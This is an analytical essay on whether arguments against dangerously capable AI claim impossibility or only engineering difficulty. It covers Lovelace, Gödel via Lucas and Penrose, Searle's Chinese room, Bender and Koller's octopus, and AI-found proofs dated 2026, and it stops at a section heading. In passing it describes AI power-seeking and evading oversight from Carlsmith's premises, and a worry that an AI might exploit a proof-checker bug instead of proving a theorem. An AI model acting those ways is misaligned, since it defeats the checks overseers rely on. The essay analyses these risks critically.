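# Arguments that AI cannot become dangerously capable: which claim impossibility and which bet on engineering difficulty

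## What separates a claim of impossibility from a bet on difficulty

On one common account, artificial intelligence becomes dangerous when it gets so good at science, planning and hacking that people could no longer stop a system working against them. One of the oldest replies is that machines will never get that good. Some critics mean that logic, mathematics or physics makes this impossible, while others mean that nobody will manage it, or not for a long time, because the work is too hard or too expensive. The two claims need very different evidence, but people often make them in the same words.

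In 1843, Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. "The Analytical Engine has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", she wrote. Shortened to "machines cannot originate anything", the sentence has at least three meanings. It could mean that no machine of any kind will ever produce something new. It could mean that this particular engine cannot, though a different design might. Or it could mean that nobody in 1843 knew how to build a machine that could, or was likely to find out soon.

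These readings differ in strength and scope. *Strength* is how firmly an argument rules something out: as impossible, impossible if some unproved conjecture holds, or merely difficult. *Scope* is what the argument covers: any machine, any digital computer, any system that learns from data, or one design. An *in-principle argument* appeals to logic, mathematics or physics to rule something out, however much effort people put in. An *engineering bet* is a forecast that something possible will be too hard, costly or slow to build, at least for some period.

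Readers disagree about how strong a claim Lovelace made. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, takes her sentence as a claim about what any computer could output, since the Engine is equivalent to a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Turing (1950) read her much more mildly, agreeing with the physicist Douglas Hartree that the evidence available to her gave her no reason to believe that the machine had this power.

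Turing also pointed out that the Analytical Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed, and the right program, it could imitate any other digital machine. If any digital machine can originate something, the Engine can too. Saying that a universal machine's design prevents it from doing something therefore means either that no digital computer can do it or that this machine is too small or too slow.

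Turing also had a guess about why people jump to the strong reading. They have seen thousands of machines, each built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything else, and they conclude that machines must be like that. He thought many of these limits came from small storage. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could hold even a thousand digits were very rare.

### How a theorem reaches the real world

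A theorem gives certainty only about the objects it covers. Applying it to real AI requires a *bridging premise*, the assumption that the formal result also holds for real systems or tasks. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than forty impossibility results that bear on AI and finds that some are too specific or have hidden assumptions that limit their use.

The "no free lunch" theorems show how much a bridging premise can matter. According to these theorems, if every possible learning problem is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well on average. Suppose a machine sees two symbols, each a 0 or a 1, and has to guess a third. There are eight possible sequences of three, and any guessing rule is right on exactly four of them. If all eight are equally likely, no rule does better than any other. Using this result to argue that machines can't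 learn requires the bridging premise that the world produces all patterns equally often. That premise is false, since night follows day and "u" usually follows "q". Some methods do beat others when problems have structure, so although the theorems are true, we can infer very little from them about what a machine could learn from a library.

Many of the results on the list limit people more than machines. They concern whether anyone can verify, explain or control an AI system, so an impossibility result is not necessarily reassuring. Brcic and Yampolskiy, for example, conclude that the results from logic rule out a 100% guarantee of security.

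### The premise that these sceptics deny

How capable would a dangerous system have to be? Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divided the case for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises. The first is that it will become possible and affordable to build systems with three properties:

- They outperform the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, engineering, military or political strategy, hacking and persuasion.
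- They make and carry out plans on the basis of a model of the world.
- Their models are good enough to represent what gaining or losing power over people would lead to.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* has a similar list of capabilities that could undermine human control. It adds evading oversight, acquiring money and computing power, and doing AI research.

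Many smaller systems working together would satisfy Carlsmith's premise, which does not require a machine that matches humans at everything, or a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks). A machine could qualify even if it wrote bad poetry or understood nothing in a philosopher's sense of the word. To defeat this premise, a sceptic has to show that machines cannot do the tasks on the list.

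Whether a sceptic has a proof or a forecast affects how far the estimated risk should fall. Carlsmith gave the first premise a probability of about 65% and the whole chain about 5%, a figure he later raised to more than 10%. Each premise assumes the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply, and the original figures imply roughly 8% for the other five premises together (0.65 × 0.08 ≈ 0.05). If an engineering bet persuaded someone to cut the first premise to 6.5%, the total would fall to about half a percent. That is a large drop, but the remaining risk is still worth worrying about, and the estimate covers only the years to 2070. A valid proof that such systems are impossible would reduce the total to zero, for 2070 and for every later date.

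Some arguments are of another kind, because they do not deny that machines could become dangerously capable. One is that a capable AI would have no motive to do harm. Another is that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out this second argument premise by premise.

### Guerzhoy's five categories

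Most lists of objections to AI risk don't sort them by strength. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) groups them by subject, so "Superintelligence is Impossible" appears under the same heading as the objection that people can always switch the machine off. Guerzhoy instead asks what sort of limit each argument invokes. He addresses arguments about language models, which are AI systems trained to predict the next piece of text and then usually trained further to carry out tasks. The standard he uses is human-level language generation. He admits that this is hard to define, and one possible definition he suggests is that even experts could not tell the machine's language from a person's in any conversation.

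| Category | What the sceptic claims | An example, as Guerzhoy reads it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Uncomputable | No computer program can do it (1a), or perhaps none can (1b) | Lovelace on the Analytical Engine (1a) |
| 2. Intractable | A program could do it in theory, but needs resources that grow too fast to be practical (2a), or perhaps does (2b) | Jerry Fodor on the "frame problem" (2b) |
| 3. Unlearnable | A practical program exists, but a language model cannot learn it from a feasible amount of data | Noam Chomsky on children, who learn a language from very little data |
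| 4. Beyond the design's capacity | A language model cannot represent what the task needs, whatever its training | Chomsky on sentences that language models will misread |
| 5. Category error | Producing human-level language is not a computation at all | Chomsky on moral thinking |

The three Chomsky examples come from a single newspaper essay, which he wrote with two co-authors in 2023. The strength of his argument differs from passage to passage.

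A problem is *intractable* in the sense used here if the work needed to solve it grows so fast that no realistic amount of computing is enough for large cases. If the work doubles with every item added, a problem with 300 items takes 2³⁰⁰ steps, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. But results of this type usually concern the worst case, and the cases people meet in practice may be much easier. This weakens Fodor's argument about the frame problem, which is to work out, after something changes, which facts the change affects and which it leaves alone. Solving it exactly is intractable in general, but Fodor did not claim that humans always solve it exactly, so Guerzhoy classifies the argument under "may be". If people manage with good guesses, machines might too.

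The split between "is" and "may be" applies only to the uncomputable and intractable categories. Guerzhoy draws it because "is" requires a proof, while "may be" expresses a conjecture or an intuition. He finds that even the arguments he can state in exact mathematical terms are far from proven, often because cognitive science has no precise account of what humans do. He also identifies arguments whose authors seem to describe a limit of present systems, but which, if correct, would establish a fundamental limit that nobody has shown to exist.

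His most useful finding is that a surprisingly large number of arguments come down to unlearnability, even when they seem to make a stronger claim. One example, which he finds in the work of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is the complaint that language models have no model of the world. A neural network could almost certainly contain one, since the universal approximation theorems show that a network with a single, sufficiently wide layer of hidden units can match any continuous function on a bounded region arbitrarily closely. But training on text might never produce the right network. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) holds that human-level AI is mathematically impossible, yet even it agrees that the capacity to represent things is not the bottleneck. It points out that the theorems show only that a suitable network exists and do not guarantee that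 training will find it.

Guerzhoy by default reads a sceptic's statement that language models lack some mechanism as a claim about learning, which partly explains why he finds so many arguments of that kind. That reading is reasonable, but what counts as "unlearnable from a feasible amount of data" changes with budgets and methods. Such an argument is therefore an engineering bet unless somebody proves that the amount of data needed explodes. Iris van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove this in 2024, but Guerzhoy found that they had proved a different claim from the one in their headline.

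Someone making a category-error argument might claim that a machine's sentences are not really language, or that its moral judgments are not really moral, and still expect the machine to produce exactly the same words as a person. That claim implies nothing about what machines will be able to do. It is relevant to danger only if the sceptic also claims that the machine's outputs will fall short of a person's.

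Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) faced the same problem in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, on the question of whether a digital machine could have experiences. They grade fourteen objections by force. At degree 1, consciousness depends on something besides computation, but a digital machine might still have it. Degree 2 covers serious practical obstacles, and degree 3 covers arguments that a conscious digital machine is strictly impossible. They place John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem at degree 3 and intractability at degree 2, whereas Guerzhoy gives intractability its own category. For questions about capability, Guerzhoy's choice seems better, because a task that really did need 10⁹⁰ steps would be permanently out of reach.

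Campero and colleagues clarify how to classify the complaint that today's algorithms lack something essential. It is a degree 2 objection if it is taken as evidence that every digital approach will have the same limitation. The same words can also be taken as a hint about what to build next, in which case they are no objection and may even support the idea that machines will overcome the limitation.

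### The argument from existing brains

The standard reply to the strongest claims of impossibility is that human brains are physical objects produced by evolution, which is a physical process. Physics therefore permits human-level intelligence, and any argument that would forbid it in every physical system must contain an error.

Carlsmith extends the point to abilities beyond the human level. The brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. Its neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer's clock can tick about ten million times faster. He thinks systems without these constraints could very likely learn and reason much better than people do. This is a sensible inference but not a proof, because fast hardware also needs the right program to reason well.

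None of this yet says anything about digital computers. For that, defenders need a longer argument, which Landgrebe and Smith set out in order to attack it:

1. The brain is a finite physical system.
2. Physical laws govern how it changes. In quantum mechanics an isolated system evolves according to U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ), where t is time, ħ is a constant of nature and H, the Hamiltonian, encodes the system's energy and so its behaviour.
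3. By the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system, and so it can simulate a brain.

The third step is the bridging premise, and Landgrebe and Smith are right that it is a conjecture about physics, even if many people accept it. The physicist David Deutsch also had to bring in a quantum computer to state it, because an ordinary computer cannot satisfy the principle in the strict sense he intended. Landgrebe and Smith's main objection is that running the simulation would require knowing H and the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, which nobody can measure. They accept that the mind is physical, and they do not claim that a brain's behaviour would be uncomputable given the right model, only that nobody can ever obtain that model. The argument from existing brains therefore does not refute their position, but it does show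 that the position depends on the step from "nobody has such a model" to "nobody ever will", which their theory of complex systems has to support. A machine might also avoid the measurement problem by doing what a brain does without copying one particle by particle.

Guerzhoy applies a version of the argument to claims of intractability and unlearnability that rely on P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems whose answers are quick to check are not quick to solve. Suppose that producing creatures capable of language is an intractable problem if P ≠ NP. Since Earth produced such creatures, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here. If forced to choose, Guerzhoy would sooner doubt P ≠ NP. The argument challenges the view that physical processes cannot tractably produce human-level language. But it is weaker than it seems, because intractability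 describes how the resources required grow as problems get bigger, and Earth provides only one solved case, which took a whole planet and several billion years. The resources required might not grow exponentially and still be far beyond any company's reach.

Brains exist, so no general law of physics forbids human-level intelligence. It is still an open question whether digital computers can have it, whether a system can get it by learning from data, and when anyone might build such a system.

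### Four questions for any such argument

Four questions help to sort these arguments:

1. How strong does its author claim it is?
2. How strong is it really, once one has checked the proof, the scope and the bridging premise?
3. What did it predict that machines would fail to do, and by when?
4. What happened?

Turing's own forecast, that machines would succeed, is a good example of how to answer the third question. In his imitation game, a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by their typed answers. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play the game so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. He called this a conjecture and saw no harm in conjectures as long as people keep them separate from proved facts.

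Lovelace's sentence is also hard to test, because it gives no date and no way to tell whether a machine has originated something. Turing tried to supply a test. When critics held that a machine can never take us by surprise, he replied that machines surprised him all the time. But he expected them to answer that the creative act was his own and that the machine deserved no credit. Someone who counts a new theorem as original will judge Lovelace wrong as soon as a machine finds one, while someone who credits the programmers can go on agreeing with her whatever the machine produces.

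## Gödel's theorem and the claim that mathematicians outrun machines

Unlike Lovelace, the philosopher John Lucas offered what he believed was a proof that machines are limited. He based it on a theorem about arithmetic that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Nobody seriously disputes the theorem, so the argument depends on the premises that connect the theorem to computers and to human minds.

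### What Gödel proved

A *formal system* is a set of axioms plus rules for deriving further statements, all explicit enough for a computer to check any proof. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel proved in his first incompleteness theorem that for every consistent formal system F that can handle simple arithmetic, there is a true sentence G about whole numbers that F cannot prove.

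Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Checking whether a given proof establishes a given formula then becomes a calculation on two numbers, which F can carry out. He constructed a sentence G that amounts to "no number encodes a proof of G in F". Suppose F proved G. Some number would encode the proof, F could confirm this by calculation, and F would then also prove the opposite of G. A consistent system can't prove both, so F has no proof of G. That is what G states, so G is true. Adding G to F as an axiom doesn't make the system complete, because the enlarged system has an unprovable sentence of its own.

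If F contains a little more than bare arithmetic, one can write out this whole argument as a proof in F. So F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued in four steps:

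1. A machine is a physical instance of a formal system.
2. So for any consistent machine that can do simple arithmetic, there is a formula that it cannot produce as true.
3. We can see that this formula is true.
4. So no machine can be a complete or adequate model of the mind.

If the argument is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human, even in principle, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*. Lucas allowed that people might one day make something of silicon with a mind of its own, because his argument was only against anything that runs on a fixed set of rules.

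The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose took the argument further in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He concluded that the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. Replying to his critics, Penrose (1996) denied that computation could explain even "the behaviour of a conscious brain". This is the strongest kind of claim about capability, and it covers every digital computer.

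### Does anyone see that G is true?

Lucas's argument goes wrong at its third step. A person can see only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F proves that too. To conclude that G is true, the person has to know that F is consistent. Mathematicians are confident of this for well-studied systems, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic. But for Lucas's argument, F would have to contain all of a person's own mathematical reasoning, and nobody knows that this reasoning is consistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the axioms from which Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, had spent years deriving arithmetic.

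Penrose thought that mathematicians could read and check the rules their own minds follow. He argued that these rules could not be too obscure to understand, because mathematicians can break every proof down into simple, obvious steps. But a program far too large for anyone to survey can also produce obvious steps. A language model has billions of numerical settings that nobody knows how to read, yet it can write a proof that a student can check line by line.

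Turing had dealt with what he called the "mathematical objection" in 1950, and Lucas wrote his paper in response, as Lucas (2003) recalled in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*. Turing accepted that any given computer will answer some questions wrongly or never answer them, but his opponents had asserted without proof that the human mind has no such limits. He also thought that people should not be too pleased when a machine fails, since they often give wrong answers themselves, and a different machine may answer the same question correctly. In Gödel's case, a machine that has G as an axiom proves it in one line.

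People even seem to have blind spots of the same kind. In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley came up with a sentence that means roughly "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, so everyone else can see that it is true, but he can't consistently say so.

Lucas's argument also covers only machines whose assertions are consistent. A computer follows its program exactly, but the program may lead it to state a false theorem, notice the mistake and withdraw it. Penrose himself made and corrected such a mistake. The first two printings of *Shadows of the Mind* treated the claim that a system is "omega-consistent", a stronger property than consistency, as a simpler type of statement than it is. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, by the logician Solomon Feferman (1995), pointed out the error and objected that Penrose used "sound" in more than one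 sense. Penrose accepted both corrections and said that his essential arguments survived them, which seems right. But no consistent F contains everything he asserted in print, and Lucas's argument likewise does not apply to a machine that makes and corrects mistakes.

### Penrose's second argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a second argument, which does not require anyone to know in advance that F is consistent. The philosopher David Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found it much more interesting than the first. Penrose complained that of his nine commentators in the journal *PSYCHE*, only Chalmers had addressed it in detail. It runs as follows:

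1. Suppose that F contains every method of mathematical proof open to humans. In short, "I am F".
2. Then F must be sound, meaning that it proves only truths. The same goes for F′, which is F plus the assumption "I am F".
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out, from the assumption "I am F", that this sentence is true. F′ should contain exactly that kind of reasoning.
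5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

Chalmers located the fault in the second step, which assumes that the reasoner is certain of being sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a computer. The contradiction may therefore be a reason to reject the assumption, and people could still be machines.

In his rejoinder, Penrose argued that trusting oneself is harmless if one restricts the subject. He considered only claims that a particular computation never stops, such as the claim that a program looking for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes will run forever. A hypothetical reasoner, B, that asserts a claim of this type exactly when it is true can believe in its own soundness without contradiction, because the paradoxical sentence that Chalmers needs is not of this type and B never has to judge it.

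The example works, but as Penrose noted, B is not a computer, since no program can settle every claim of this type. The restriction doesn't help a computer, because "F is consistent" is itself a claim that a computation never stops, namely a search through F's proofs for a contradiction. A consistent machine that proved its own soundness would therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. So the argument does establish a limit on machines, but to extend it to people, Penrose needs human mathematicians to be certain of their own soundness in the way they are certain of a proof. They may only have well-founded confidence in it, which a machine can have too.

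In a 1951 lecture, Gödel concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems about whole numbers that people could never solve. Lucas and Penrose have to rule out the second possibility, and neither proved it false. Their claim that thinking machines are impossible therefore rests on a conjecture about people.

### Three proofs in 2026

Lucas and Penrose claim that people grasp mathematical truth in a way that no computation could, and that people can produce mathematics that machines can't. Only the second claim bears on danger, because Carlsmith's premise is about what systems can do.

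The Gödel argument is hard to test because it includes no date and no specific theorem that machines will fail to prove, and no single theorem could be out of reach of all machines. In practice, it can be read as predicting that difficult research mathematics will remain a human activity. Three results in 2026 tested that prediction.

**Unit distances.** In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points in a row, spaced one unit apart, give eight pairs, and a three-by-three grid with the same spacing gives twelve. Erdős found that a finer grid gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant and C/log log n shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs,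 for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many *n*.

*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the proof in one shot, and that people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Erdős's grid corresponds to a simple extension of the whole numbers. The model used an infinite sequence of larger and larger extensions, called number fields, to build lattices in many dimensions and then project them onto the plane. Its chain of thought, the intermediate steps a language model writes before it answers, includes the remark "Number fields deserve a closer look."

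*Remarks*, by nine mathematicians, checked the argument and gave a shorter version. *Beyond the Library* (2026) followed with 14,831 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It assumed two older theorems without proving them.

In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck says that the model invented nothing fundamentally new and "just executed like an amazing mathematician". Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine, thinks the same experts would have found a counterexample had they spent as much time looking. Most of them had believed Erdős was right. Even so, this is the cleanest of the three tests, since nobody guided the model towards the proof.

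The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can reach unlimited speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) gave a proof that it can, under a smooth outside force. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to write and check a version in Lean.

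The agents had a lot of help. OpenAI's staff chose the problem, assigned its possible answers to different groups and passed useful ideas between them. They also moved agents over from other problems after about 100 agents had solved a similar problem for frictionless fluids. The approach relied heavily on work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. They had built such "blowups" out of infinitely many layers of well-behaved solutions, but had not managed to keep the outside force smooth.

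Credit is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Anthropic's Levent Alpöge were working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's tools. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports Buckmaster's concern that OpenAI had taken up their line of research. OpenAI denies having seen their work, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force.

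The Lean check shows that OpenAI's theorem is true, but not that the accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) explain in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the computer checked a different proof from the one in OpenAI's paper. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five and uses a different calculation. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

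The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes below any point can stray from a simple estimate. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), which also describes months of expert guidance. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge steered the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

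Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the result. Their checks covered four things:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
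- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several checkers was a precaution. Discoveries of bugs in Lean's core and in other checkers had spiked earlier in 2026 because AI had become very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a checker built in response, with a proof that it never accepts a false statement.

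### Why these proofs do not refute Penrose

None of this strictly contradicts Lucas or Penrose. Lean is a fixed formal system, and a program that listed every possible Lean proof in order of length would eventually reach a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, if one exists. Gödel's theorem therefore never ruled out that a machine would find one. The same is true of almost all published mathematics, because mathematicians rarely need more than the standard axioms of set theory. In practice, the listing program would take far too long. The difficulty of searching among so many possible steps, which has nothing to do with Gödel's theorem, is what kept machines out of research mathematics for so long.

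Still, mathematicians can restate the Riemann hypothesis as a claim that a certain computation never stops, which is the type of sentence to which Penrose restricted his second argument. Penrose could reply that Lean can prove this particular sentence but cannot prove its own consistency. That is true, but people have no special way of knowing that Lean is consistent either. The guarantee for Breitner's checker holds only relative to set theory, so anyone who doubts set theory would have to justify it from further assumptions. Claude can follow that reasoning too. It helped Breitner write an earlier checker, later abandoned, that justified each of its steps in set theory.

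A defender could also give up the claim about output and keep the one about insight. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check without understanding it, from an intelligible proof, which gives mathematicians ideas they can use. They argue that a real solution has to be both, and that AI can now produce logical proofs that are not intelligible. The Riemann proof fits this description for now. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks it as the least "digested" of the three results announced that day and expects understanding it to take some time. The unit distance proof fits much less well, since nine mathematicians had turned it into a short, readable argument by the time it was announced.

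Even if the claim about mathematicians' insight is correct, it does not make machines less capable. Gödel's theorem doesn't either. It prevents a system from proving its own consistency, but the system does not need that proof to design a weapon or break into a network.

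## The claim that programs manipulate symbols without understanding them

If Penrose's defenders give up their claim about what machines can produce, they can still make one about what machines can understand. The philosopher John Searle started with understanding, and argued that no program understands anything merely by running, however good its answers are.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man in a restaurant gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story. Searle (1980) called their view "strong AI" in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. He had no objection to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying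 the mind.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room and given three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that his answers become "absolutely indistinguishable" from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

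Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program has only syntax (symbols and rules for handling them) and no semantics (what the symbols mean). The argument applies in principle to every digital computer. But he regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and he allowed that people might build another, perhaps out of different materials, if it had the brain's power to cause understanding.

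Searle answered several objections in the paper. According to the *systems reply*, the man is one part of a larger system, and the whole system, including the rule book and the scratch paper, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. Everything in the system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. To anyone who said that a part of him now understood it, he replied that the only evidence was the good answers, and that whether good answers prove understanding was the point in dispute. That is fair, but it shows only that the systems reply is unproved, not that it is false. Searle's step from "he does not understand" to "no part of him does" is also doubtful, since a part can have a property that the whole lacks.

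The *robot reply* puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection to the world. Searle pointed out that anyone who makes this reply concedes that handling symbols is not enough for understanding. He then imagined himself inside the robot, in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands back move the arms, but he knows none of this and is still only matching shapes. He gave a similar answer to the suggestion that a program could simulate every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. A man could do the same by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese.

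### From "no beliefs" to "no threat"

In 2014 Searle reviewed *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI, for The New York Review of Books. He wrote that superintelligent computers have "literally speaking, no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency", so the prospect of their rising up and killing us is "not a real danger". He argued that worrying about a malicious machine makes sense only if its malice is real, and that real malice requires consciousness. He also denied that Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had literally played chess.

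Kasparov lost to Deep Blue whether or not the program understood chess. Hibbard (2014) wrote in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* that "the danger of artificial intelligence is in its behavior". In a reply to other critics, the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote that the main concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". A system that makes such decisions in pursuit of a badly chosen goal could do great harm without hating anyone. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from MIRI, a research institute that studies such risks, gives a small real example from 2012, when faulty trading software at the firm Knight Capital made millions of trades in 45 minutes and lost $440 million. Bostrom had said in *Superintelligence* that he assumed nothing about whether a superintelligent machine would have real mental states.

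Searle accepted most of the reply's premises. He agreed that behaviour is enough "for many purposes", such as flying planes, driving cars and winning at chess, and he found it easy to imagine people programming robots to kill every human in sight. In his review, he denied that machines could have a real motive to attack us, but not that they could become very capable.

The Chinese room can't show that AI will never be dangerously capable, because Searle stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Suppose that speaker is an expert in computer security, and someone passes in a request for a way to break into a power company's network. The man in the room then hands back a working plan without knowing what it is. The dangerous systems Carlsmith describes use a model of the world to plan, and Searle would deny that their symbols represent anything. But a plan can work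 as long as the symbols track the world and guide what the system does.

Searle assumed such a program for the sake of argument, so his stipulation isn't evidence that one can exist, either. His conclusion is the same however capable machines turn out to be. It limits capability only if we add the premise that a system without understanding will eventually perform worse than one with it. The Chinese room gives no reason to believe that premise, though MIRI accepts that the equivalent might be true of consciousness, since nobody knows what consciousness does for human thinking.

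### The octopus and the sum

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller tried to supply that premise for language models. Searle's thought experiment doesn't specify how the programmers came up with the rules. Bender and Koller asked what a system could learn from training data that contained only *form* (marks, sounds or bytes). They defined meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I, a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to convey. Understanding "Open the window!" requires getting from the words to the speaker's wish, which concerns a real window. Text contains only the expressions, so they concluded that training a model to predict text "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

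"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) illustrates this claim with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. An extremely intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for suggestions, O can only send something like "Cool idea, great job!", and A reads a meaning into it. Then a bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. O has no idea what she means and cannot help.

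The story doesn't prove that O would fail, because Bender and Koller stipulate the failure, much as Searle stipulates success. O has also overheard only two people, whereas a language model learns from what millions of people have written, including about sticks and bears. Bender and Koller replied that the quantity makes no difference, because people constantly have new things to say and so O "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs".

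Unlike Searle, Bender and Koller made a prediction about behaviour: a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They tried two tests on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Asked for help with a bear, it produced advice such as "Take one stick and punch the bear". They also had it continue the words "Three plus five equals" five times. It gave seven, six, ten and five, and once no number. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM" (language model).

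The prediction failed within the year. GPT-3, a much larger model that OpenAI had also trained only to predict text, could do simple sums, and Guerzhoy treats this as evidence against Bender and Koller. He suggests that GPT-2 may just have been too small, or that a model may be able to learn something like a model of the world from text alone. He adds that other researchers showed in 2023 that even small transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, can learn arithmetic.

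Addition also shows what is wrong with the point about memorising. There are infinitely many sums, but a child who knows the hundred sums of two single digits and the rule for carrying can do all of them. A system that finds the rule behind its examples doesn't need to have seen every case. Whether a particular model will find the rule depends on its design, data and training, not on the definition of meaning. Guerzhoy therefore classifies the paper's "in principle" claim as a category error and its prediction as a claim about what models can learn.

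### Stochastic parrots

Bender and three co-authors coined the phrase "stochastic parrots" in a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models. The paper describes such a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms". The phrase is hard to test as it stands because it doesn't specify a task that such a model must fail.

Guerzhoy makes the claim testable by taking the comparison literally. The paper often likens language models to *n-gram models*, which choose each word according to how often it followed the previous few words in the training text. An n-gram model with a fixed window can't add whole numbers of arbitrary length, because the digits it needs may fall outside the window. If language models worked like that, their design would rule out human-level language, however much they were trained.

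The argument relies on this comparison to connect its premise to its conclusion, and the comparison is poor. A transformer can draw on thousands of earlier words at once and perform many steps of calculation on them. The clearest evidence against the comparison is the unit distance proof, which OpenAI's model can't have stitched together from passages it had seen, because nobody had written the proof before.

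### "John is too stubborn to talk to"

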